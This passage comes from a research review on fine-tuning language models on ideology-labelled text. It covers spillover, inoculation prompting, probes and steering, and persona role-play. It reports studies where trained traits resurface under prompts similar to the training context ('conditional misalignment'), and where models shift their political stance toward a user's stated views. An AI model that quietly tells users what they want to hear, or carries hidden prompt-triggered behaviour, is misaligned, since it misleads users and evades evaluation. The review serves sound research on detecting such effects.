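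Graham and colleagues also compared training with few-shot prompting, putting five of the same questions and answers in the system prompt. On economics, the examples produced most of the shift that training did. On other topics they produced less, and the right-leaning examples produced little. Training used 200 examples, each seen four times, but the larger number alone doesn't easily explain the difference on other topics, since the two methods had similar effects on economics. Training evidently changes something that the model also uses for other subjects.

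GPT-4.1 moved to the right after training on the balanced answers, which is the result most directly relevant to a labelled model. The researchers suggest that even balanced economics answers have right-leaning implications relative to the original model. If so, the model started to the left of those answers, and training pulled it towards them. Training on equal amounts of text from both sides can still shift a model's default.

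Mixing in general-purpose examples only partly reduced the political shift. With one such example for every economics example, the left-leaning copy kept about half of its average shift and still differed from the original model in all ten political categories. The right-leaning copy differed in only two.

When every training example comes from one side, naming that side in the prompt adds little. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* trained a separate model for each political position and reports only marginal improvements when the prompt also named the position, since each model already expressed it by default. This kind of training seems to have less effect on questions further from politics. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal and conservative conversations and found smaller shifts on such questions, though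 the training still affected a test of gender bias.

### When a change isn't ideological

A change in a model's default answers isn't necessarily political. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team. One learned from 99 examples with teams from the American South, and the other from 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Terry hypothesised that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

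The models answered nine political questions, each with a number from 0 to 9. Both copies' answers differed from the original model's, mostly in the same way. Both copies supported abortion and the right to bear arms more than the original did. The original put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the copies spread theirs out.

Terry offers two possible explanations. The training consisted entirely of confident opinions, so the models may have learned to express opinions where the original would decline to give any. Or they may have become less coherent. The coastal model once replied "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection" when asked to explain why it supported abortion so strongly.

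Either explanation could apply to a model trained on nine and a half million tweets. A test of its default therefore needs a comparison model trained on nonpolitical tweets, because a general loss of caution could otherwise be mistaken for a change of ideology.

### Why one topic moves another

Spillover would make sense if a model uses some of the same internal parts for many political topics. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for such parts in four Llama and Qwen models. They trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of each model on each of the six IdeoINST topics, then compared the activity of individual neurons, the small units whose activity rises and falls as the model processes each token. For neuron $i$, the difference is

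$$d_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}(j)-a_i^{\text{left}}(j)\right)^2}$$

where $a_i(j)$ is the neuron's activity at token $j$ in one of the copies and $N$ is the number of tokens in the responses. A neuron counts as a general political neuron if $d_i$ is above a threshold for all six topics. These made up about 4.35% of neurons. Another 0.65% were specific to a topic.

To test whether these neurons affect the answers, the researchers recorded the neurons' activity in a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted it into the untuned model as it wrote. Inserting the general neurons' activity moved answers to the right across topics, while inserting the topic-specific neurons' activity mainly affected answers on their own topic.

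Zhang and colleagues then repeated the one-sided training with the general neurons frozen. Spillover fell by 20% on average, and the models still learned the topic they were trained on. Some of the remaining spillover may come from neurons the method missed, or from changes in earlier layers that alter the frozen neurons' inputs.

Training on only one side can reduce the loss by pushing the shared neurons in the same direction for every prompt. When the training data has labeled tweets from both sides, a push that helps with conservative tweets hurts with liberal ones, so the model has to make the neurons' activity depend on the label. This training doesn't determine how the neurons behave when a prompt has no label.

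### How a label can contain the change

The best evidence comes from experiments on language rather than politics. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems with half of the answers in Spanish and half in French. When they then asked it general questions without telling it which language to use, it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. It had learned a mixture of the two languages, much as the GPT-2 trained on both parties' pooled tweets had learned a mixture of the parties.

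Next, they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only. When they removed the prompt and asked general questions, the model reliably answered in French. When they labelled only the French half instead, it answered in Spanish. The researchers call this inoculation prompting, because asking for a trait during training makes the model less likely to show it later.

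The experiment suggests that labelling only one side's political data would be a mistake. A model trained on labelled conservative tweets and unlabelled liberal ones would probably become liberal by default.

In another experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and every example had the Spanish prompt, which didn't mention capitals. Without the prompt, the model still answered in English, but often in capitals. Training had therefore changed its default for capitals, which the prompt left out, but not its default language. The separation wasn't perfect, because the prompt also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well.

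Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt works by making the answers less surprising. The mathematics of training shows why this could matter. Before the model picks a token $y$, it gives every possible token a score $z$ and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss on the correct token is $-\log p_y$, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1$$

Training therefore pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a Spanish opening word has a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.90 with it, the push is 0.99 without the prompt and 0.10 with it. A smaller push tends to cause smaller changes to weights that also affect answers to other prompts.

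In a further experiment, the researchers taught a small Qwen model to answer in capitals after the prompt "You are Alice", in Spanish after "You are Bob", and in ordinary English after "You are a helpful assistant". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish, using one of the two persona prompts. Training with "You are Bob" suppressed the Spanish about as well as training with an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. Training with "You are Alice" suppressed the capitals less well, for unknown reasons. A label can therefore work through a learned association even if its words don't describe the trait, though not equally well in every case.

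The word "conservative" in a prompt already has many associations for the model, so it should make conservative opinions less surprising. It does little to predict hashtags, insults or spelling mistakes, which account for far more of a tweet's loss than its politics does. If this explanation is right, tuning on tweets could change the model's default style a lot while barely changing its default politics. Asking for "a conservative tweet" instead of "a conservative perspective" in the training prompts might also keep some of the style out of the default.

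### Is it the meaning or just the wording?

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested the proposed mechanism on a Qwen model. Before any training, prompts that asked for the trait in the training data lowered the model's average loss on that data from 3.70 to 3.36. Neutral prompts didn't lower the loss, and they generally didn't stop the model from acquiring the trait. Both results fit the idea that a prompt has to make the data less surprising to stop the model from acquiring the trait.

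A rival explanation is that the model connects the trait with the whole training context rather than with the meaning of the prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary prompt can confine a trait to contexts containing that prompt, as long as the prompt stays the same throughout training. Grant and colleagues also saw some of this, since the remaining trait mostly disappeared when they changed the system prompt between training and testing.

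If a tuned model gives its old answer to "Should the government ban assault weapons?", tuning may have changed its answers only when an ideology is named, or the question may just look nothing like the training instructions. These explanations are hard to separate in the 2023 recipe because every instruction begins with "Generate a" and includes the word "perspective". "Generate a perspective towards gun control" would be a harder test because it keeps that wording and leaves out only the ideology.

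Rotating the label helps with unfamiliar wordings, but it may make the model's default less safe. Grant and colleagues trained a model on responses that agree too readily with the user and scored the result from 0 to 100. When trained without a prompt, the model scored 94. Training with prompts drawn at random from a set of three reduced the score to 41, and training with a single fixed prompt reduced it to 6 on average. He and colleagues also drew from three terms for each side, but their terms sat in an otherwise identical instruction, so the effect may be smaller in their case. Riché and Warncke, however, found that rephrasing the prompt makes the model depend less on arbitrary wording.

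### Prompts that bring the ideology back

A model that answers a plain question normally may still show the effects of training on other prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that trained behaviour can return when a prompt is similar in form to the training prompt, even if it means the opposite. A model tuned to speak for political ideologies might therefore answer "Generate a neutral perspective towards immigration" with a partisan tweet, because the prompt differs from the training instruction by one word.

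The labels "left" and "right" are also ambiguous because both have everyday meanings. A user who asks for "the right perspective on school closures" probably wants the correct one. Graham and colleagues found that, when asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, models trained on right-leaning answers were more likely to choose right over left, while left-trained models preferred left. If political training can affect answers about directions, a phrase like "the right perspective" could plausibly trigger a conservative answer.

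Similar wording doesn't reliably predict which prompts will do this. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on answers in capital letters, with a prompt that asked for capitals. They then measured how often the models used capitals under many other prompts, such as ones that called for an announcement. They also measured how similar each prompt was to the training context, both in its text and in the model's internal state just before it started to answer.

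The internal measure had rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 with the return of the capitals, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly. For text similarity, the correlations were −0.24 and −0.19. The internal measure looks like a good way to choose which prompts to test, though Kwon and colleagues don't show that the internal state causes the capitals to return.

### The prediction for ideology

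If labels work for ideology as they do for language, a model trained on balanced, fully labelled text should show a clear partisan gap when the prompt names a side and little change when it doesn't. This prediction goes beyond the Spanish and French experiment, in which the unlabelled half became the default. With both sides labelled, neither would obviously replace the model's original default, and the capitalised Spanish experiment makes it plausible that the model would keep that default.

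The figures in the table are invented. As in the earlier example, 80% of one side and 10% of the other approve of the policy, and the model approved of it 60% of the time before tuning.

| Result of tuning | Approval, first side named | Approval, other side named | Approval, no side named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels contain the change | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| Default becomes the average of the sides | 80% | 10% | 45% |
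| First side leaks into the default | 80% | 10% | 75% |

All three models would get the same marks in a test that always names a side.

Balancing the training data should help keep the model's default answers stable, because the effects of left- and right-leaning text partly cancel out. Suppose a model's default score $S$ is −0.6, and that unlabelled training would take it to −1.0 on left-leaning text or +0.6 on right-leaning text. These are shifts of −0.4 and +1.2. If shifts simply add up, training on an unlabelled half-and-half mixture would move the default by their average, +0.4, to −0.2. If labels reduced each shift to a tenth of its size, the default would move only to −0.56, a change hardly anyone would notice. A model that starts on the left has more room to move right, so a small rightward drift seems more likely than a leftward one.

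No published study seems to have tested this prediction. Stammbach and colleagues, Koniaris and colleagues, and He and colleagues all named the ideology or party in their test prompts. Törnberg and colleagues compared a model's answers under different labels, not its unlabelled answers before and after training.

### How to test it

The test takes little extra work for anyone who already has a model tuned with ideology labels, since it mostly involves asking questions without the label. The researcher should ask the model the same political questions before and after tuning, in at least three forms: a plain question, the training instruction with the ideology left out, and a multiple-choice question with an option to decline.

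The results should include the shares of left, right, neutral and declined answers as well as the average score, $S$. A model that gives only neutral answers has an $S$ of 0, but so does one that gives fiercely left-wing answers half the time and fiercely right-wing answers the other half. The results should also include some measure of style, such as length or insults.

To test spillover, the researcher could remove every tweet about one topic, such as immigration, before training. The model should still show a partisan gap on immigration when the prompt names an ideology. Spillover is useful there, because a user who asks for a conservative view expects one on any subject. It is harmful when the prompt names no ideology, so those answers on immigration should stay the same as before training.

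Near-synonyms of the labels need a separate test. "Progressive", "Republican" and "right-wing" should make the model answer from the matching side, but "neutral", "balanced" and "the right answer" should not make it take a side. Prompts that only hint at politics are harder cases, such as when a user mentions going to church or working for a trade union. Kwon and colleagues' measure of internal similarity could help pick the riskiest prompts from a longer list.

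The comparison models matter as much as the questions. The test can reuse the unlabelled model from the earlier protocol and add two others, one trained on tweets with only one political side labelled and one trained on non-political tweets. If labels confine the change to prompts that name an ideology, the fully labelled model's default answers should be closer to the original model's than the unlabelled model's are. If the model trained on non-political tweets has moved as far from the original as the fully labelled one, the cause is probably tuning on tweets in general.

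A team that finds a leak can add examples of the behaviour it wants to keep. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that unwanted traits, such as capital letters or a poetic style, can leak into answers to prompts that don't ask for them. They reduced the leaks by taking a small set of examples without the unwanted trait, pairing them with varied neutral prompts and repeating them until they made up a quarter of the training. For a political model, these examples could be the original model's own answers to ordinary questions. The answers need careful checking, because leakage rose substantially when examples with the unwanted trait got into the clean set.

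The operator can also avoid changing the default by keeping the adapter separate from the original weights. The server then applies the adapter only when a request names an ideology and sends everything else to the untuned model. This leaves the default exactly as it was, provided that the software can tell which requests name an ideology. That is easy when users choose from a menu but harder when they type free text, because "the right perspective" could mean the correct view or the right-wing one.

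## Whether the model adopts a perspective or performs one

When a tuned model writes that taxes are too high, it may have adopted conservative views, or it may be imitating a conservative. Neither description is precise enough to test, so this section starts with what tuning could have changed.

### Three things tuning might produce

At the least, tuning could teach a model a style of writing, such as the slogans, hashtags and insults that one side uses more than the other. It could also give the model a picture of what a group thinks, which it uses when asked for that group's view, even on issues not covered in training. Or it could create a standing commitment, meaning a political lean that affects answers even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. "Commitment" here refers only to behaviour, not to feelings or desires.

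| Test | Style only | Picture of the group | Standing commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt names a side and asks for a yes or no on an unfamiliar issue | Little better than guessing | The group's usual answer | An answer pulled towards one side, even when the prompt names the other |
| The prompt names no side | Political answers stay as they were | Political answers stay as they were | Answers lean the same way on many topics |
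| The user argues against the answer | No particular pattern | Depends on the role in the prompt | The lean persists |

A model can have all three. The model tuned by He et al. seems to have learned mostly style, since tuning improved the emotions in its tweets more reliably than the stances. The moral themes also improved, which suggests that it learned something about the groups too.

Testing a model on an unfamiliar case is a good way to tell whether it understands an ideology or only uses its vocabulary. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Bialy had seven models apply John Rawls's and Robert Nozick's theories of justice to a world of sentient geometric shapes. Rawls accepts inequality only where it benefits the worst off, while Nozick judges a distribution by how people came to own what they have. One model showed a sophisticated understanding of the theories, while others gave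 confused or generic answers.

Whether a model adopts a perspective or performs one may depend on its size. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters responded similarly to a short persona and a detailed description of the ideology, while larger models used the extra detail. A small model may therefore react to the word "conservative" without having a detailed representation of conservatism.

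### Five positions, five models

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) pose this question in the title of their paper, *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, which first appeared as *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*. They tuned five versions of each of three base models (Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3), one each for the progressive left, left wing, centre, right wing and conservative right.

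The training data drew on about 250,000 statements by 447 American politicians, which GPT-4o turned into first-person answers. Each politician was placed on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right) based on whose bills they had co-sponsored. The models also learned to fill in blanks in party manifestos, rank statements by how well they fit an ideology, and identify the subjects of bills.

Tuning separated the broad camps more clearly than neighbouring positions. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the tuned progressive-left and centre models were 7.4 points apart, compared with 2.4 for untuned models told which position to take. The progressive-left and left-wing models differed by only 1.0 point and the two right-wing models by 1.9, and neither difference was statistically significant.

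One test asked each model whether it would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills in Congress. The researchers calculated an ideology score from the decisions and compared it with the scores of real politicians who held the same political position. This is a good check on whether a model is only imitating style, because a decision to co-sponsor contains no slogans. The table shows the average of the paper's distances across the five positions, ignoring their direction. A distance of 1 means one standard deviation from the average politician.

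| Base model | Untuned, position named | Tuned, position not named | Tuned, position named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 1.06 |
| Mistral | 1.35 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3 | 1.67 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Tuning helped Mistral and Llama-3 but made Phi-2 worse. Paschalides and colleagues count a distance within 1 as a good match. By that standard, 7 of the 15 untuned models and 7 of the 15 tuned ones matched. The paper's table marks 8 untuned and 13 tuned models as matching, apparently by a looser standard.

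Even these distances are uncertain. An appendix gives the average real score as 0.114 for the progressive left and 0.246 for the left wing, but the distances imply averages of about 0.16 and 0.31. If the appendix is right, the untuned Llama-3 scored closer to both groups (0.111 and 0.222) than the tuned versions did (0.263 and 0.277).

The prompt for each bill also named the sponsor's party. Since the ideology score depends on whose bills a politician supports, a model could get a plausible score by backing one party's bills without understanding any of them.

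These results don't establish that the models adopted beliefs. The "position not named" condition left out the name of the ideology, but it seems to have kept the system message used in training, which describes the model as having a "strong and unwavering political ideology". The answers show which ideology each model expressed when it was told to have one. Testing whether a model holds a position without that instruction would require asking it questions without the system message.

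### A political direction inside the model

Researchers can also look at the model's internal activity. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If conservative text tends to land further along some line through that space than liberal text does, the line is a political direction. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that calculates a point's position along that line.

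Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for such representations in three models, including Llama-2-7b-chat, which He and colleagues tuned. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians and recorded its internal activity just before it began writing. They fitted probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure of ideology calculated from votes in Congress. The probes used the output of attention heads, which combine information from different tokens.

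For Llama, a probe on the best of the 1,024 attention heads ranked politicians left out of the fitting with a correlation of 0.85. Averaging over 32 heads raised the correlation to 0.87, and more complicated probes did no better.

Recognising a politician's party would account for much of this. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and don't overlap in ideology. If a probe separates them perfectly and its order within each party has a correlation of $w$ with the true order, the overall rank correlation is

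$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,w$$

A probe that ordered each party's members at random would score 0.75. A score of 0.87 implies a $w$ of about 0.5, so the probes seem to partly distinguish moderate from hardline members of the same party. The probes also ranked news outlets by slant, with a correlation of 0.80 for Llama, although Kim and colleagues had fitted them only to politicians.

Llama therefore already had a usable ordering of American politicians before He and colleagues trained it. Their tuning may mainly have taught the model when to use its existing picture of each side and how people on Twitter would express that side's views.

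Tam started with 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A probe at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.945, and 0.935 on tweets not used to fit it. The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one, so guessing would give 0.5.

When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The probe's result measures something different, but if its scores follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the parties' average scores would be right about 83% of the time. The model's internal activity apparently contains partisan information that its answers don't reflect.

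### What happens when researchers alter it

Researchers can also push the activity along the direction while the model writes. For an attention head with activity $x$, the altered activity is

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\hat\theta$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the political direction, $\sigma$ is how much the head's activity normally varies and $\alpha$ sets the size and direction of the push. Kim and colleagues used this kind of steering to make a model's text more liberal or more conservative.

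In Tam's version, tested on 150 prompts, pushing the model left or right changed the content of its completions as well as their tone. It completed a sentence about a $15 minimum wage with benefits reported by the Economic Policy Institute when pushed left, and with costs reported by the Cato Institute when pushed right. Some completions quoted real politicians from the appropriate side, but Tam could not trace the quotes to them.

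The push also changed the answers to a question about where to move. The left-leaning answer suggested Austin and Portland, and the right-leaning one suggested Oklahoma City and Omaha. Advice on cars and home energy did not become partisan. The direction is evidently linked to sources, people and places as well as to partisan vocabulary. Tam describes examples but doesn't count how many of the 150 prompts changed in each way.

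Removing the direction didn't reliably make the model neutral. Its description of Bernie Sanders became factual, but it still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests the partisan information may occupy several dimensions or reappear in later layers.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering models by altering attention heads shifted their political answers in several languages. This suggests that the heads control more than the style of English-speaking partisans.

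In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) found that a direction fitted to politicians' votes carried over well to judging bias in text but less well to simulated voting. Zhang's 2026 thesis of the same title extends the work to three models. When Zhang pushed Llama-2 to the left, it labelled most of a set of neutral or mildly partisan statements as conservative, and when pushed to the right, it labelled many of the same statements as liberal. A person's judgement of where the middle lies can shift in a similar way.

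Llama-3.1 often did the opposite, and the result changed with the number of heads Zhang altered. With 32 heads, the correlation between the push and the bias labels was −0.55, but with 64 it was +0.94. Because its effect can reverse with this setting, the direction isn't a dependable control for the model's politics.

In the voting task, Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Models answering as liberals chose Biden however strongly Zhang steered them. The conservative answers were erratic, and steering Llama-2 to the right made it more likely to choose Biden. Zhang suggests that the persona in the prompt may fix the model's internal state too firmly for steering to change it, or that choosing a candidate depends on other representations.

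### What a direction shows about belief

A probe that accurately predicts ideology from a model's activations shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Altering the direction the probe identifies can provide stronger evidence, because if the output changes in the expected way, that direction probably plays some part in producing it.

Neither result shows that the model holds a political belief. Any system that can write for both parties needs a way to distinguish them, and an axis with a party at each end would be enough. Zhang also found that the text-based direction partly tracked politicians' ideology when a vision model processed their official portraits, with a correlation of 0.54. This is evidence that the model links faces with politics, but not that it agrees with the senators pictured.

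To test whether the model has a standing commitment, researchers would have to measure its position on the axis when the prompt names no side and check whether that position affects ordinary answers. They would also need to know what the axis measures. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can mix several concepts. An apparent liberal-conservative axis might partly measure party membership or attitudes to authority.

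### How deep a one-line persona goes

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found that giving a model a persona changes its internal associations, which would stay much the same if the persona were only superficial. They gave eight models a system prompt such as "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and recorded the internal activity for 9,493 common words.

They also built 33 axes of meaning from pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or soft and hard. A word's position on an axis is

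$$\cos(\mathbf{h}_c(w),\,\mathbf{a}_{f,c})$$

where $\mathbf{h}_c(w)$ is the activity for word $w$ under persona $c$, and $\mathbf{a}_{f,c}$ is axis $f$ under the same persona. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

In Llama 3.1 8B with no system prompt, whether a word leaned liberal or conservative was almost uncorrelated with whether it leaned good or bad (a correlation of 0.02). Words that leaned liberal also tended to lean good with the liberal persona (0.75), as did words that leaned conservative with the conservative persona (0.79). The personas also changed less obvious associations. "Collective" aligned with "strong" and "successful" for the liberal persona but had almost no relation to them for the conservative one.

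The researchers then used word2vec, an older and simpler method of representing words, to train one model on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and another on conservative ones. The differences between these two models correlated with the differences between the two personas, at an average of 0.64 across the eight language models. A one-line prompt had therefore reproduced part of the effect of training separately on each side's text, which is hard to explain if the language models had learned only partisan styles.

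Kozlowski and colleagues also fitted probes for truth to uncontroversial statements, such as facts about films, with no persona in the prompt. The probes remained accurate on similar statements when the model had a political persona, except that the accuracy of one type fell from 97% to 88% with the conservative persona. On disputed claims, the probes' readings varied with the persona. For claims that liberals usually endorse, one probe gave a median probability of being true of 86% with no persona and 98% with the liberal one. With the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% for every type of probe.

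If the model had a hidden verdict that stayed fixed while it played a character, these readings should have stayed steady. The probes may instead measure what is true from the character's point of view. They may also partly measure the upcoming answer, since they use the model's activity just before it responds. Either way, a truth probe can't simply reveal what the model "really" thinks about abortion while it plays a conservative.

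Even with the conservative persona, the probes classified many disputed conservative claims as false, and the model rarely denied climate change. Some of what the model represents as fact evidently does not change with the persona.

### The role-play account

These findings fit the account in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which describes a chatbot as playing a character. Training on human writing equips a model to continue text by many kinds of speaker, and the prompt narrows down which one. The model needn't settle on a single character at the start. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a model that is supposed to have chosen an object may name a different one each time the user regenerates the last reply, and each object fits the earlier answers.

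In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic developed a related idea, the persona selection model. On this view, a model learns a range of characters in early training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users normally meet. The model's default political answers would then be those of the assistant character. Kozlowski and colleagues add that changing the character also changes how the model's concepts relate to each other.

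On this account, a single labelled model plays the character that the label selects, and tuning on tweets makes that character more specific. If the model expresses both sides' views equally well, neither can be its own view.

The strongest objection to the view that a model only performs a perspective is that one-sided training also changes what it says when nobody assigns it a role. This spillover can be stronger for one side than the other. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only on answers about crime and guns, 94% of its answers on gender leaned left after left-leaning training, but only 18% leaned right after right-leaning training. Graham and colleagues' results are better evidence for the objection because their test questions were more ordinary.

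Defenders of the account can reply that one-sided training changes which character appears by default. In American writing, people who oppose gun control often favour lower taxes as well, so training on the first opinion makes a character who holds both more likely. This explains spillover. But if that character appears whenever no role is assigned, the model has a standing commitment in the sense used here, and its answers are equally slanted whether or not we attribute them to a character.

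Equal skill at both voices doesn't rule out a commitment to one of them, which weakens the other half of the objection. A good debater can argue either side and still vote for one. A commitment would have to show up in the answers the model gives without a label. The language experiments on inoculation prompting suggest that labels can keep a trained trait out of those answers. If so, a model trained with labels could learn two detailed characters without either becoming its default.

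### Speaking for a side and agreeing with the user

The instruction "Answer as a conservative" assigns the model a perspective, and a steerable model should follow the instruction. The prompt "I'm a conservative. Should taxes be lower?" states only the user's perspective. If the model's own stance shifts towards the user's in response, the model is being sycophantic, which means telling people what they seem to want to hear.

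In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this in ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on political topics from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They use the term "ideological mimicry" for a shift towards the position the conversation suggests. In one experiment, they put a short biography of the user before each survey question and varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education.

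Only the user's stated ideology had a large effect on the answers. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open models, 0.61 for Haiku and 0.68 for Luna. Demographic details had small and inconsistent effects, so the models weren't simply guessing people's politics from their age or race.

Users don't have to mention their politics to get this effect. The researchers also wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded wording, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Suggestive premises had larger effects on average, though some of that may be agreement with the premise rather than a change in policy stance.

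*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, on disputes between countries, models tended to support the side whose language the user wrote in.

An assigned side can also affect readers' opinions more than a model's default lean. In a persuasion experiment, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that people moved towards the side a model was instructed to argue. When the models discussed the topic without such instructions, their effects on opinions did not differ significantly.

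Evaluating a political model requires two measurements: the partisan gap in its answers when the prompt assigns it a side, and the gap when only the user's politics change. If the model is meant to speak for either side on request, the first gap should match the gap between real groups and the second should be close to zero. Tuning on labelled data could also widen the second gap, because a user who mentions being conservative uses the same word as the training instruction. Adding training examples in which users state their politics and get the ordinary answer might help.

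### How firmly models hold a position

Assigning a persona can immediately shift a model's political stance, even when its default stance is clear. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Gemma-3-12B scored −2.73 by default on an economic scale from −10 to 10. It scored +6.94 with the persona of a free-market supporter and −7.42 with that of a Marxist. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that right-authoritarian personas moved every model it tested in the intended direction. Left-libertarian personas had mixed effects on the smaller models' economic answers, but moved all the models with at least 70 billion parameters as intended.

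These shifts show that the models follow assigned roles. They are weaker evidence about whether the models are committed to any view, because a person with firm views could also answer as a Marxist if asked to. Pressuring a model without assigning it a role is a more informative test. Alali and colleagues found that models kept their stance on some issues and changed it on others, depending on the prompt. Grok-3-mini was the most persistent and Mistral-7B the least. No prompting technique changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians.

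*Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) defines a model's "ideological depth" by how many political features the model has internally and how well it can take either side without refusing. This is closer to the opposite of the firmness that the term suggests. Confusingly, the abstract also links resistance to steering with a more entrenched ideology, while the body of the paper treats refusal as a lack of ability.

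On questions with a liberal and a conservative answer, Gemma-2-9B could answer either way, but Llama-3.1-8B often refused when told to be conservative, especially on disputed social issues. Steering Llama's internal activity lowered the probability of a liberal answer only from 96% to 80%, while steering Gemma's lowered it from nearly 100% to 45%.

Kabir and colleagues report that one model can have 7.3 times as many political features as another of similar size. They counted features using sparse autoencoders, separate programs that break a model's activity into more interpretable parts. The autoencoder for Llama came from its base version, not the chat version they tested, so the tool could account for some of the difference. A refusal is also ambiguous, since safety training could make a model refuse even if it represents conservatism in detail.

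Their consistency score is closer to a measure of firmness. If a share $p$ of the answers is liberal and the rest conservative, it is

$$1-4p(1-p)$$

A model scores 1 if it always gives the same answer and 0 if its answers are split evenly. A model that gives nine liberal answers in ten scores 0.64. Both models were most consistent when playing a liberal, even more than with no role, and less consistent when playing a conservative. Their answers varied most when they had no role and received conservative arguments, or played a conservative and received liberal arguments.

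Telling the model to take a side influenced it more than giving it an argument for that side, but the conservative role was still unstable. This is a problem in a simulated debate, where that role has to hold up against liberal arguments in every round. Tuning on labelled text might make it more stable. Researchers could test this by giving the tuned and untuned models the same opposing arguments, once with a side named in the prompt and once without. If tuning made a difference only when the prompt named a side, the model would have become better at holding a role. If its answers without a named side also became harder to change, and all leaned in the same political direction, that would be evidence of a standing commitment.
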